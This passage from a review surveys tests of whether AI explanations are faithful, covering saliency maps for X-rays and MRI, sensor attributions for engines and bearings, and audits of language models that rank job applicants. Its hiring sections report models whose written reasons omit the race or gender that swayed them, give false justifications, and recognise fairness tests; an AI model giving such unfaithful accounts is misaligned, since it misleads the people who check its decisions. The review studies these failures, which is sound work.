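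Adebayo and colleagues measured this effect with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two heatmaps put the pixels in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The heatmaps of the trained and randomised networks stayed similar when they ignored the signs of the attributions, but when they kept the signs, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. A heatmap that shows only the size of each attribution therefore leaves out its sign, which depends more on training.

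Some newer methods also have trouble with this test. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* reports the effect of randomising only the last block of several networks. The predicted class changed for between a third and two thirds of the images, but heatmaps from a method called LeGrad kept a correlation above 0.93 with the originals. The other heatmaps passed, which the study considers a weak guarantee. Passing shows that a heatmap depends on the network's weights, but the heatmap can still highlight the wrong things.

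### Comparing heatmaps with a radiologist's outline

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested seven methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on a set of chest X-rays. A separate group of radiologists outlined the findings on the same images, which showed how closely experts agree.

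The researchers compared outlines and heatmaps in two ways. They divided the area inside both shapes by the area inside at least one of them. They also used the pointing game, which is the share of images in which the heatmap's strongest point falls inside the outline. The pointing game is less strict. In one of their examples, the area ratio was only 0.078, but the strongest point still counted as a hit.

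Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods but worse than the second group of radiologists. Its overlap with the reference outlines was about a quarter lower on average, and its hit rate was 29% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where the hit rate was 66% lower. For two findings, a collapsed part of the lung and lung tissue filled with fluid, Grad-CAM matched the reference outlines better than the radiologists did. Even when the networks detected a finding accurately, the heatmap could miss its location. They detected medical devices such as tubes with an AUC of 96.9%, but the heatmap's strongest point fell on the device in only 35.7% of cases.

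A faithful heatmap can score low on this test. If a network detects COVID-19 from the letters in the corner of an X-ray, a faithful heatmap highlights the letters and does not overlap the disease, while an unfaithful one that always highlights the lungs scores well. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the network or the explanation method was at fault.

Overlap scores also need a baseline, because a heatmap spread evenly over an image puts 5% of its attribution inside a tumour that fills 5% of the image. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* uses the lesion's share of the image as the chance level in its test on 47 patients.

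### Removing and restoring the highlighted parts

Deletion and insertion leave the expert out and use only the network's output. Suppose a network gives an X-ray a score of 0.9 for pneumonia, and a heatmap ranks four regions of the image from A, the most important, to D. The researcher removes the regions in that order and runs the network each time:

| Regions removed | None | A | A, B | A, B, C | All |
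|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With the horizontal axis scaled from 0 to 1, the area under this curve is 0.30. If another heatmap ranked the regions in the opposite order and the scores were 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, its area would be 0.70. A smaller area is better for deletion, because removing the most important regions first should lower the score quickly. Insertion starts from an empty image and restores the regions from most to least important, so a larger area is better.

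Akter and colleagues used both tests, together with overlap, on networks that distinguish three types of brain tumour in MRI scans. They trained an ordinary network and a second one with the extra goal that the Grad-CAM heatmap should move with the scan when someone flips or crops it. This goal shifted the heatmaps towards the tumours, even though it included no information about where the tumours were.

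| Measure | Ordinary training | With the extra goal | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest point inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% | higher |
| Share of attribution inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% | higher |
| Area under the insertion curve | 0.73 | 0.78 | higher |
| Area under the deletion curve | 0.36 | 0.41 | lower |
| Score for removing whole regions | 0.57 | 0.57 | higher |

The second network's heatmaps showed no clear gain in faithfulness, though a doctor would presumably prefer them. They scored better on insertion, worse on deletion and no differently when the researchers removed whole regions instead of pixels.

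One possible explanation is that the network can recognise a tumour type in more than one way. Earlier work showed that cues outside the tumour, such as which slice of the brain a scan shows, predict the type in this dataset. If either the tumour or its surroundings are enough, restoring the tumour first raises the score quickly, which gives a good insertion result. Removing the tumour first leaves the surroundings in place, so the score stays high and the deletion result is poor. Occlusion has the same problem when an applicant has two certificates and needs only one, because hiding either certificate leaves the other in place. For pituitary tumours, both networks were right about 94% of the time or more, though the strongest point of the heatmap lay inside the tumour in only 7% of scans for one network and 13% for the other.

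The differences in insertion and deletion scores are also small. Each score varied by about 0.07 across five splits of the patients, and Akter and colleagues used only one random start. The gain in overlap was larger relative to its variation, so the improvement in location is more certain than any change in faithfulness.

### Language models that read X-rays

Newer medical systems often combine image reading with a language model, so a doctor can ask whether a patient's heart is enlarged and get an answer in words. These vision-language models cut the image into patches. As they produce each word, they give every patch a weight, called attention, that determines how much information they take from it. Developers often colour the image by these weights and present the result as an explanation.

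Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, checked whether the coloured patches are the ones that matter to the model's answer. They covered the patches of each X-ray with grey one at a time, up to 256 per image, and recorded how much this weakened the answer. They correlated these effects with the attention weights. The table also compares how much of the attention and how much of the effect fall inside the box a radiologist drew around the finding.

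| Model | Correlation between attention and effect | Share of the effect inside the box | Share of attention inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | −0.10 | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| MedGemma, five layers retrained | −0.05 | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| MedGemma, all layers retrained | −0.17 | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | −0.12 | 3.1% | 19.8% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.14 | 0.5% | 6.6% |

MedGemma relied on the relevant part of the X-ray more than its heatmaps suggest, and Qwen3-VL much less. A doctor who chose between the two models by their heatmaps would choose the wrong one. Only LLaVA-RAD's attention correlated positively with the image's effect on its answers, but that effect was almost zero, since the model gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time.

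Changing the explanation method did not help. Integrated gradients had correlations with the size of the effect of between −0.21 and −0.28 for the three versions of MedGemma, and a method that covers random parts of the image had correlations close to zero.

The negative signs may not be reliable, since the correlations for MedGemma's attention were about +0.06 on a second set of X-rays. The safest interpretation is that attention is almost unrelated to which patches matter. Covering one patch at a time also misses evidence that appears in several places, because the model can still use the remaining copies. Sadanandan and Behzadan report these correlations only for the language models, so it is unclear how high a good heatmap would score.

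The overlap tests included two ordinary X-ray classifiers. Both passed, although one had only about 21% of its attribution inside the radiologists' outlines, close to the 22% maximum that any method found for a language model. That classifier passed because its heatmaps fitted the outlines better than shuffled ones did. Some language-model heatmaps did too, in the best case beating shuffled heatmaps on at least one measure for eight of the ten findings.

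The insertion test separated the two groups only slightly. One classifier had an area of 0.690 when the researchers restored patches in the order of its heatmap and 0.666 when they restored them in random order. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small for a heatmap that is supposed to show what the network used.

A model can rely on the right region even when no usable heatmap exists. CheXagent, a model built for chest X-rays, does not give access to its attention, so Sadanandan and Behzadan covered the whole area a radiologist had boxed and compared the effect with covering a random area of the same size. Covering the box weakened the answer much more on one dataset, but on the other the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. All these models have at most about eight billion weights, so the results may not hold for the largest systems.

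### The objection that deletion creates unrealistic images

Like occlusion, deletion may change the score because the altered image looks strange rather than because evidence is missing. Insertion has the same weakness because it begins with an almost blank image.

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested how much this matters by repeating the deletion test with four ways of removing a patch. They used a network that classifies breast MRI scans as healthy, benign or malignant. Three of the methods painted over the patch with black, white or the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, stops the network from taking any information from the removed patch, so nothing has to replace it. This is possible because the network is a transformer, which handles an image as a set of patches.

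| Way of removing a patch | Random order | HiResCAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.358 | 0.346 | 0.347 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.383 | 0.342 | 0.332 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.388 | 0.327 | 0.323 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.417 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

The figures are areas under the deletion curve, so lower is better. With black patches, every method does about as well as removing patches at random, and HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, does slightly worse. With attention masking, all three clearly beat the random order. A researcher who used only black patches would have concluded that the heatmaps were useless.

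The likely reason is that the black was far darker than anything in the scans, at ten standard deviations below the average brightness. A few such patches ruin the image wherever they are, so it hardly matters which ones the researcher removes first. The network was right about only 57% of the test scans. Poolpol and colleagues rightly argue that an explanation should be faithful to a weak model as well as a strong one, but the best method for this network may not be the best for a more accurate one.

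Grad-CAM also ranked higher partly because it explains the score for one class, such as "malignant", while plain attention gives the same heatmap for every class. When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's heatmaps over the three classes to make the comparison fairer, its area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than plain attention's 0.407.

One remedy for unrealistic inputs, which Poolpol and colleagues attribute to Hooker and colleagues, is to remove the highlighted pixels from all the images and retrain the network, so that it learns from images with gaps. In this test, several explanation methods did about as well as random rankings of the pixels. But a retrained network may switch to another criterion that predicts the label equally well, so the result partly reflects the data rather than the original network. Another method, ROAD, instead fills the gaps with values that keep the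 image closer to the network's training images.

Researchers can also use this objection to excuse poor results. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) presents a new heatmap method that had the best insertion score on a set of medical images but did worse than most of the other methods on deletion. The paper attributes the poor deletion score to the test, because replacing tissue takes medical images far from the training data, and notes that the method was never significantly worse than the others on everyday photographs. This explanation may be right, but insertion also uses incomplete medical images, so a researcher who distrusts the deletion result for this reason should be cautious about the insertion result too.

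Testers can remove part of the problem by comparing each heatmap with a random order, using the same replacement, because the altered images look strange in both cases. The researchers who swapped the letters on COVID-19 X-rays used a similar control, repeating the swap with 1,000 random patches. Their edited images also looked more like real X-rays than images with grey squares do, which makes it easier to attribute a change in the score to the missing evidence.

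### Sensor heatmaps for jet engines

Maintenance engineers face the same problem with sensor records. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, trained networks to predict how many more operating cycles a jet engine will last. The data come from a NASA simulation, and each forecast uses sensor readings from 30 cycles. A heatmap of such a record has a cell for every sensor in every cycle.

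The researchers drew heatmaps for 40 test engines and applied four tests. They used integrated gradients and occlusion to explain an LSTM, a network that reads a record step by step, and attention to explain a transformer of similar accuracy.

| Test | Integrated gradients | Occlusion | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the forecast after deleting the top 20% of cells | 35.8 cycles | 35.3 cycles | 12.6 cycles |
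| Distance from the original forecast with only the top 20% restored | 11.7 cycles | 10.7 cycles | 39.1 cycles |
| Correlation after adding slight noise | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Correlation with a retrained network | 0.63 | 0.56 | not tested |

A change of 35 cycles is large, since the networks never predict more than about 125. An engineer would learn much less from the attention heatmap about what drives the forecast, but the comparison is slightly biased against attention. Its heatmap gives all sensors in a cycle the same value, so deleting the top 20% removes six of the 30 cycles entirely. Because engines wear slowly, the other 24 presumably contain much the same information. With the two heatmap methods that can single out a sensor, the deletion can remove that sensor's readings from the entire record.

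Nguyen and colleagues deleted a cell by setting it to zero, the sensor's average reading in their data. This is less strange than a black square, but an engine with some worn readings and some average ones may still be unlike any in the training data. They don't report the effect of deleting a random fifth of the cells, so it is hard to judge how much of the 35 cycles is due to good ranking. Occlusion also has an advantage in this test because it too works by setting cells to zero. On engines that run under six different operating conditions, occlusion moved the forecast by 61 and 52 cycles, and integrated gradients moved it by 42 and 35.

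All three heatmaps barely changed when the researchers added noise equal to 5% of each sensor's normal variation. This stability is weak evidence of faithfulness, because the attention heatmap was just as stable as the others, and a program that coloured every record the same way would get the maximum stability score of 1.

The agreement between retrained networks is more informative. Correlations of 0.56 and 0.63 mean that two LSTMs with the same design and data often ranked the sensor readings differently. Both heatmaps could still be faithful, because equally accurate networks can use different criteria. Either way, if last year's heatmap highlighted the exhaust temperature, this year's network may rely more on another sensor. Nguyen and colleagues compared only two networks, so typical agreement could be higher or lower. They recommend that anyone who files a heatmap with a maintenance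 report include its deletion curve and its agreement with a retrained network.

### Attributions that engineers can compare with mechanics

A diagnosis based on a vibration record is harder to explain in this way, because the knocks occur at different moments in each record. *CENDRe* (2026) reports that explanations of networks that diagnose bearings showed no recognisable pattern over time, but that the networks relied on specific frequencies, including a sharp peak at about 2,000 Hz. An engineer can at least check whether a damaged part of that machine would vibrate at that frequency.

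Chen and colleagues developed CS-SHAP, which computes Shapley values for pairs of a pitch and a pulse rate. They first tested it on simulated records, where they knew which pulses distinguished the faults. All records contained the same harmless pulse. One fault added a pulse at a pitch of 2,500 hertz that repeated 100 times a second, and another added a pulse at 3,500 hertz that repeated 125 times a second. The network classified 99.98% of new records correctly, and CS-SHAP assigned credit to the pulses that distinguished the faults and none to the harmless one. Grad-CAM and ordinary SHAP, which assign credit to moments in time, did not produce useful explanations.

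For real recordings from Case Western Reserve University, the researchers knew from the bearing's geometry that a crack in the outer ring should knock 107.55 times a second and one in the inner ring 162.45 times. Attributions to pitch alone were confusing because a damaged inner ring and a damaged ball both made the machine vibrate at roughly 3,300 to 3,500 Hz. For the inner-ring fault, the pitch-only method gave this range both positive and negative credit. CS-SHAP separated the two faults by their knocking rates.

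The explanation for healthy bearings is less reassuring. One of the two largest contributions came from the absence of outer-ring knocks, which is a good reason, and the other from a steady hum at 360 vibrations a second, twelve times the speed of the shaft. The hum may be specific to that machine, in which case it would be a shortcut. The network's perfect test score can't rule this out, because the researchers split their samples at random and the test set probably contained near-copies of the training records. An engineer could check by recording other healthy bearings, a more precise follow-up than most heatmaps of medical images suggest.

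Exact Shapley values for so many pitches and pulse rates would take far too long to compute. *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) shortens the computation by grouping neighbouring values and considering only two cases for each group, removing it from the complete record and adding it when everything else is missing. The number of cases therefore grows only in proportion to the number of groups. The method replaces a removed part with values from other recordings instead of a blank, which partly addresses the objection to deletion, but the combined record can still be one that no machine would produce.

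#### A second output that physics can check

An engineer still has to decide whether an attribution fits the mechanics. In *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) automate this check by training a network to output both the type of fault and the number of knocks per second. A separate formula gives the rate that the named fault should produce. For the bearings from Paderborn University, this is 76.3 knocks per second for an outer-ring fault and 123.7 for an inner-ring fault. If the network reports an outer-ring fault, a rate of 75 agrees with that diagnosis, but a rate of 110 conflicts with it, and the program can send the case to an expert.

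A large gap between the two rates was a good warning sign of a wrong diagnosis on the Paderborn data. Only 0.03% of diagnoses were wrong when the gap was below 5 knocks a second, as it was for 79% of the reported faults, compared with 15.3% when it was above 20. The check also caught some of the network's most confident errors. Among diagnoses with a stated confidence above 99%, 7 of 905 were wrong when the gap exceeded 10, compared with 7 of 15,960 when it did not.

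The check supplements the network's own confidence but does not replace it, because confidence was still better at detecting errors overall. Confidence ranked a wrong diagnosis as more doubtful than a correct one 98.3% of the time, compared with 97.0% for the gap in rates. On a second dataset, with three shaft speeds, the figures were 96.9% for confidence and 87.1% for the gap.

The check also fails when both outputs are wrong in the same way. In one run, the network classified 182 recordings of damaged bearings as healthy. The check does not cover these errors, although a missed fault is the most expensive kind. A network that has memorised particular bearings might also name the wrong fault on a new bearing and give the rate that matches that wrong fault. Memorisation is a real possibility here, because the network was right about 98.6% of the Paderborn recordings, and Vieira and colleagues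 got scores that high on this data only when training and test recordings came from the same bearings.

The second output also does not prove that the first one depends on the knocks. The network cannot be counting knocks, because each Paderborn record it receives lasts 16 thousandths of a second, long enough for about one knock from a damaged outer ring. These recordings were all made at one shaft speed, so a network could learn one rate for each fault. On the data with three speeds, the network's average error was 6.1 knocks a second, compared with 9.4 for the best fixed guess per fault, so it did use some information about speed. The researchers think it may pick up properties such as how quickly the ringing dies away.

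Despite these weaknesses, the check uses a number that depends only on the shape of the bearing and the speed of the shaft, so mistakes by the network, in its training labels or by the engineer don't change it. A radiologist's outline is less independent, since radiologists disagree about where a disease begins and ends, and it gives only a location. Hiring has no comparable reference value, because no formula gives the number of points that a certificate should add, and hiring labels often record only the employer's earlier decisions. A tester can still change something that should make no difference, such as the name on a résumé, and see whether the score changes.

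## Controlled tests of models that rank job applicants

Economists have long tested employers for discrimination by sending out made-up applications that differ only in the applicant's name. The same test works on a language model and requires no access to the model's weights. Experimenters can also vary the qualifications to see which ones the model rewards.

### Estimating the weight of each criterion

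Real résumés are poor material for such a test because strengths tend to come together. If applicants with a certificate also have more experience, comparing scores with and without the certificate measures both. Experimenters avoid this by writing a résumé for every combination of the properties they want to study. With one qualification and one personal detail, four résumés are enough. A model might score them like this:

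| | Man's name | Woman's name |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | 80 | 78 |
| No certificate | 70 | 72 |

The average score is 79 with the certificate and 71 without it, so the certificate adds 8 points on average. Both names average 75, so the name has an average weight of zero. But the certificate adds 10 points for the man and only 6 for the woman, so an average weight of zero does not prove that the model ignores the name.

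With more properties, researchers fit a linear model to all the scores:

score = base + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + error

Each x is 1 if the profile has a certain property and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is the weight of that property. If every combination occurs equally often, a weight is the difference between two averages, as in the table.

In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues estimated such weights for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They work for Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers that uses the model. They wrote 10,800 profiles of web developers and 16 project descriptions, paired every profile with every project, and had the model rate the chance of a hire from 0 to 10. Their reference candidate was a European man with a master's degree, a strong record on the platform, and the skills, experience and daily rate the client wanted.

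| Difference from the reference candidate | Change in score |
|---|---|
| One year of experience when the client wants five | −2.25 |
| No past projects on the platform | −1.2 |
| Clearly different technical skills | −0.7 |
| Closely related technical skills | −0.3 |
| Prefers remote work when the project is on site | −0.5 |
| Daily rate above or below the client's €400 | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
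| Woman's name or Arabic name | about 0 |

By these weights, a beginner with the wrong skills and no past projects loses 2.25 + 0.7 + 1.2 = 4.15 points. Adding the weights like this accounts for 90% of the variation in the scores. A more flexible model that allows properties to interact accounts for 93%, so Gemini scored these profiles almost as if it were adding fixed points for each property. However, the profiles all followed one template and varied in only about ten ways, and real résumés vary in many more.

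Most of the large weights are easy to defend, but the penalty for a low daily rate is not. Gemini had to justify each score in a sentence or two, and wrote that a rate below the offer "may indicate limited experience", although every profile stated the developer's years of experience. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that freelancers may charge less to win work or because they need the money, and that the client would then be turning down a bargain.

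Names had no average effect, but they changed some of the other weights, as in the example with four résumés. Men with Arabic names lost an extra 0.07 points for lacking past projects and 0.07 fewer points for lacking experience, which are tiny differences next to a penalty of 2.25. The format of the task mattered more. When the researchers had Gemini rank three profiles instead of scoring them separately, skills became by far the most important criterion, and names and education also gained weight. For a second occupation, writing web pages for search engines, women's names lowered the average score significantly. An employer who wants to know a model's weights therefore has to measure them for the particular job and task format.

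Hoffmann and colleagues also explain how to compare the model's weights with human preferences, but they have not yet done so. Recruiters would rate the same made-up profiles, and they would have a reason to answer honestly because they would know that their ratings determined which freelancers the platform later recommended to them. The same calculation would then give the recruiters' weights. Even a close match would not show that the model's weights are right, since the recruiters' preferences may be mistaken.

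### Whether the better applicant wins

An estimated weight shows what moves a score, but not whether the model picks the right person. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with pairs of résumés for which the right answer is known. The researchers used language models to write résumés with exactly the qualifications required in real job advertisements. They then made weaker copies that lacked one to three of these qualifications, and stronger copies that added one to three the advertisement listed as preferred. The model should choose the applicant who has all of the other's qualifications and more. Other pairs had the same qualifications in different words, and for these the model should decline to choose.

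They tested nine models, including these six:

| Model | Picked the better résumé, one difference | Picked the better résumé, three differences | Declined to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |

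The ranges cover résumés written by two models, and the last column is for software engineering jobs. Neither kind of test is enough alone. For example, Llama 3.3 70B looks excellent in the last column, but it often declined to choose even when one applicant was clearly better. Most of the other models' errors on unequal pairs were also refusals to choose. These do less harm than picking the weaker applicant if a person then reads both résumés.

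GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 did well, but they still failed in roughly one case in ten when applicants differed by only one missing qualification, which is probably a common difference between applicants for a popular job. On real résumés from an online forum, the share of correct choices fell by an average of nine percentage points across the nine models. The right answers come from the job advertisement, so the test measures whether a model applies the stated requirements, not whether those requirements predict good work.

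#### Scores, yes-or-no decisions and checklists

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) used the same method to compare ways of asking for a judgment. They wrote 210 résumés, 15 for each of 14 jobs in India. For each job, one résumé met the requirements exactly, seven lacked one or more of three required qualifications, and seven had one or more of three preferred extras. Fifteen people who worked in the relevant fields agreed with the intended order in about 80% of their comparisons, so a few of the answers treated as correct are debatable.

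Four models with public weights judged each résumé 20 times. The table shows the share of jobs for which the average score, or the frequency of "shortlist" decisions, fell after the researchers removed required qualifications.

| Model | Decision, one removed | Score, one removed | Decision, three removed | Score, three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 7% | 86% | 36% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50% | 79% | 86% | 100% |
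| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0% | 79% | 14% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 100% | 79% | 100% |

The comparison somewhat favours scores over decisions, because even a tiny fall in the average score counts as a response. It is less informative about the preferred extras, since a decision that is already "shortlist" cannot improve. But a decision should change when three requirements are missing, and for two of the models it usually didn't.

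One of the jobs was for a software engineer, and its requirements included experience with web interfaces, databases and automated testing. MiniMax-M3 gave the résumé that met the requirements an average score of 72.0 out of 100. The average fell to 59.5 when three required qualifications were removed and rose to 81.2 when three preferred ones were added. But when asked for a yes-or-no decision, the model shortlisted every version every time. The missing qualifications were criteria for the score but not for the decision, so an accurate explanation of the score would mislead anyone who wanted to know why the applicant was shortlisted.

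An employer could use the scores and set its own cutoff. A cutoff of 60 would reject only the weakened résumé, while a cutoff of 75 would also reject the applicant who met every requirement. The models' own yes-or-no decisions are little help in choosing a cutoff. Roy and colleagues found that the cutoff that best reproduced those decisions across all the jobs was 53 for MiniMax-M3, which fits the example, but 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. A score of 72 would be above the cutoff for MiniMax-M3 but below it for the other two.

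The models also differed in how much each skill affected their scores. For a mid-level engineer, removing the evidence of database skills lowered the score by about 4 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra, 8 with MiniMax-M3 and 20 with GPT-OSS-120B. Removing the evidence of automated testing raised DeepSeek's score by about 2 points, although the advertisement listed automated testing as a requirement.

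A checklist makes the model state whether each qualification is present, so a person can check the entries. All four models reliably identified the preferred extras. But when the researchers removed a required qualification, the checklists showed the removal in 26% of cases for MiniMax-M3 and 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with the other two models in between. In the remaining cases, a recruiter reading the checklist would not learn that the requirement was missing. The models may have inferred the skill from the rest of the résumé, since a backend engineer probably does know databases, but the checklist is supposed to record evidence.

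### Position, chance and names

When a model compares applicants, their order can become a criterion. Roy and colleagues showed four models each pair of résumés in both orders, and all four picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second. The difference was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and both picked the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. In groups of four, the strongest applicant was most likely to be picked when listed last.

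Other models favour the applicant listed first. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested two models with public weights (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3) and three without (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5). Across these models, the applicant at the top of a list of four gained about 0.11 places in the ranking. The advantage is small, but nothing about the applicant justifies it. An employer can cancel most of this effect by running the comparison in every order and averaging the results, though that takes 24 runs for four applicants.

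Chance also affects who gets shortlisted. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) ran two recent OpenAI models seven times each on 572 real CVs for 11 jobs, changing nothing between runs. They averaged the seven scores to find the top five applicants for each job. A single run left out 18% of these applicants with GPT-6.1 Sol and 30% with GPT-6 Luna. When one run shortlists an applicant and the next rejects them, nothing in the CV explains the difference.

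In this experiment, each model answered seven questions about a CV, covering topics such as required skills, seniority and education. A fixed formula then turned the answers into a score. Anyone can read the formula, but it doesn't show how the model arrives at its answers, so the system as a whole is not a readable model.

Ul Haq and colleagues also tested two "decision models", which give probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. JEV changed only 3% of its shortlist between runs. Laya gave identical results every time but could barely tell suitable applicants from unsuitable ones, with an AUC of 52%. JEV and the OpenAI models reached only 63% to 65%. These AUCs depend on the suitability labels in a public dataset, but they show that a model can give consistent results without being useful.

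Random variation can also hide discrimination. When the researchers added a line with a name, gender, ethnicity or region of origin, 4% to 15% of GPT-6.1 Sol's original top five dropped out, fewer than the 18% that differed when nothing had changed. A tester who changed the name on one CV and saw the applicant fall off the list could easily mistake chance for bias. JEV's scores varied less, so the researchers could detect small effects, none larger than 0.37 points out of 100.

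#### Do newer models still respond to names?

Older results differ. An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 gave Black men slightly lower scores than white men, whereas Castleman and colleagues found that several models favoured Black and female applicants when they had to choose between equally qualified applicants. GPT-5 showed almost no difference.

Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons between groups in hiring, lending and medical triage. None was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In hiring, Black applicants got ratings about 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, which may be a small real effect or chance. The data rule out a penalty of more than about 0.05 places for Black applicants in the hiring rankings, but the estimates for lending and triage are less precise.

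An ordinary side-by-side test would not have revealed any bias, because the models always ranked four applications as equal when only the name differed. They did the same when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties do not show any special care about race. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models in a separate session what such a request was for, 89% of the answers described a test of fairness or bias. A model's behaviour in an obvious test may not predict its behaviour at work, so they disguised the test by mixing stronger and weaker applications and spreading the names evenly among them. The share of such answers then fell to 2%.

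Roy and colleagues found no significant differences between American names for three of their four models, but the fourth, Nemotron-3-Ultra, gave the same surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. With Indian surnames, none of the models showed a significant difference between caste groups overall, but GPT-OSS-120B gave one weakened résumé a score of 55 under one surname and 78 under another. Similar gaps in other cases ran the opposite way, so they may be due to chance, but an applicant scored 55 instead of 78 is still at a disadvantage.

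Vohra and Ravikiran also used very short instructions, which may matter a good deal. Karvonen and Marks found almost no bias with short instructions that included a warning against discrimination. But when they kept the warning and added Meta's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white candidates with the same résumé. Removing the passages about diversity from the company description made little difference. The newer models might pass this more detailed test too, but we can't tell from results with short instructions.

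### Whether the written reasons are true

Language models can give a reason for each decision, but those reasons may not reveal bias. When race or gender changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decisions, its reasoning showed no sign of it. Karvonen and Marks found the same for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash whenever these models showed a clear bias. They searched the explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and neither check found any mention of race or gender.

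*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a program that automates the search for such omissions by testing many possible concepts on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. It reports a concept only if changing it significantly affects the decisions and the model's output rarely mentions it in the cases where the decision changed. The program found some unmentioned biases in hiring. Testers don't need to suspect race or gender beforehand, but the program can only find biases involving the concepts it tests.

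Some of the reasons models give are false as well as incomplete. Castleman and colleagues found that models choosing between equally qualified applicants sometimes wrote that the two were equal but then justified picking one by its "better formatting", though the formatting was similar.

When a model's stated reason for rejecting an option is that it lacks something, researchers can test that reason by adding what was missing. Rastogi (2026) did this with trivia questions in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* The "candidates" are answer options about films and people, not job applicants, and each has a short profile. One question asked which of two films had the director who died later. Llama 3.1 8B chose one film, and its stated reason for rejecting another was that the profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence with a date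 of death to that profile and asked again, the model switched to that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence of about the same length in the same place did not change the answer.

The results are mixed. The main test used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on about 380 questions. In 25 of them, the missing fact led the model to choose the rejected option and the irrelevant sentence did not. The reverse happened in 7, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. With six options per question instead of four, the count was 32 to 15, which was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. With three other models, all related to Qwen, the count was only 10 to 6.

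The clearest effect was unrelated to the stated reason. In the test with six options, the model chose the edited option more often when Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence to the profile it had rejected by name than when he added one to a profile it had not mentioned. The rejected option was probably the runner-up, so any edit to it could change the model's choice. The sentences with the missing fact also read more naturally than the irrelevant ones, and the main effect weakened when Rastogi compared only pairs that read about equally naturally.

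Adding a missing fact may not reverse a decision even if the stated reason was true, because the rejected applicant may have other weaknesses. In a pilot, however, about 32% of specific complaints were wrong, because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact. The models were small and mostly from 2024, so the result may not apply to current ones.

#### Evidence that self-explanations help

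There is also good evidence in favour of self-explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They give the observer a case and the model's answer, then ask for a prediction about a second case that differs in one or two properties. The observer makes the prediction once without the model's explanation and once with it. If A is the share of correct predictions,

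gain = (A with explanation − A without) ÷ (1 − A without)

For example, if the explanation raises the share from 75% to 82%, it provides 7 of the 25 possible points, a gain of 28%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. One dataset concerned whether an employee would soon leave a company, and others concerned patients, incomes and moral dilemmas, but none involved résumés. The explanations helped for every model, with gains between 11% and 37%. They also helped more than explanations from a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. A model's explanation of its own decision therefore seems to contain information that another model's explanation lacks.

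The observers were five other language models, so these results do not show whether recruiters would benefit. For 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would hit four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would not intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, contrary to its explanation.

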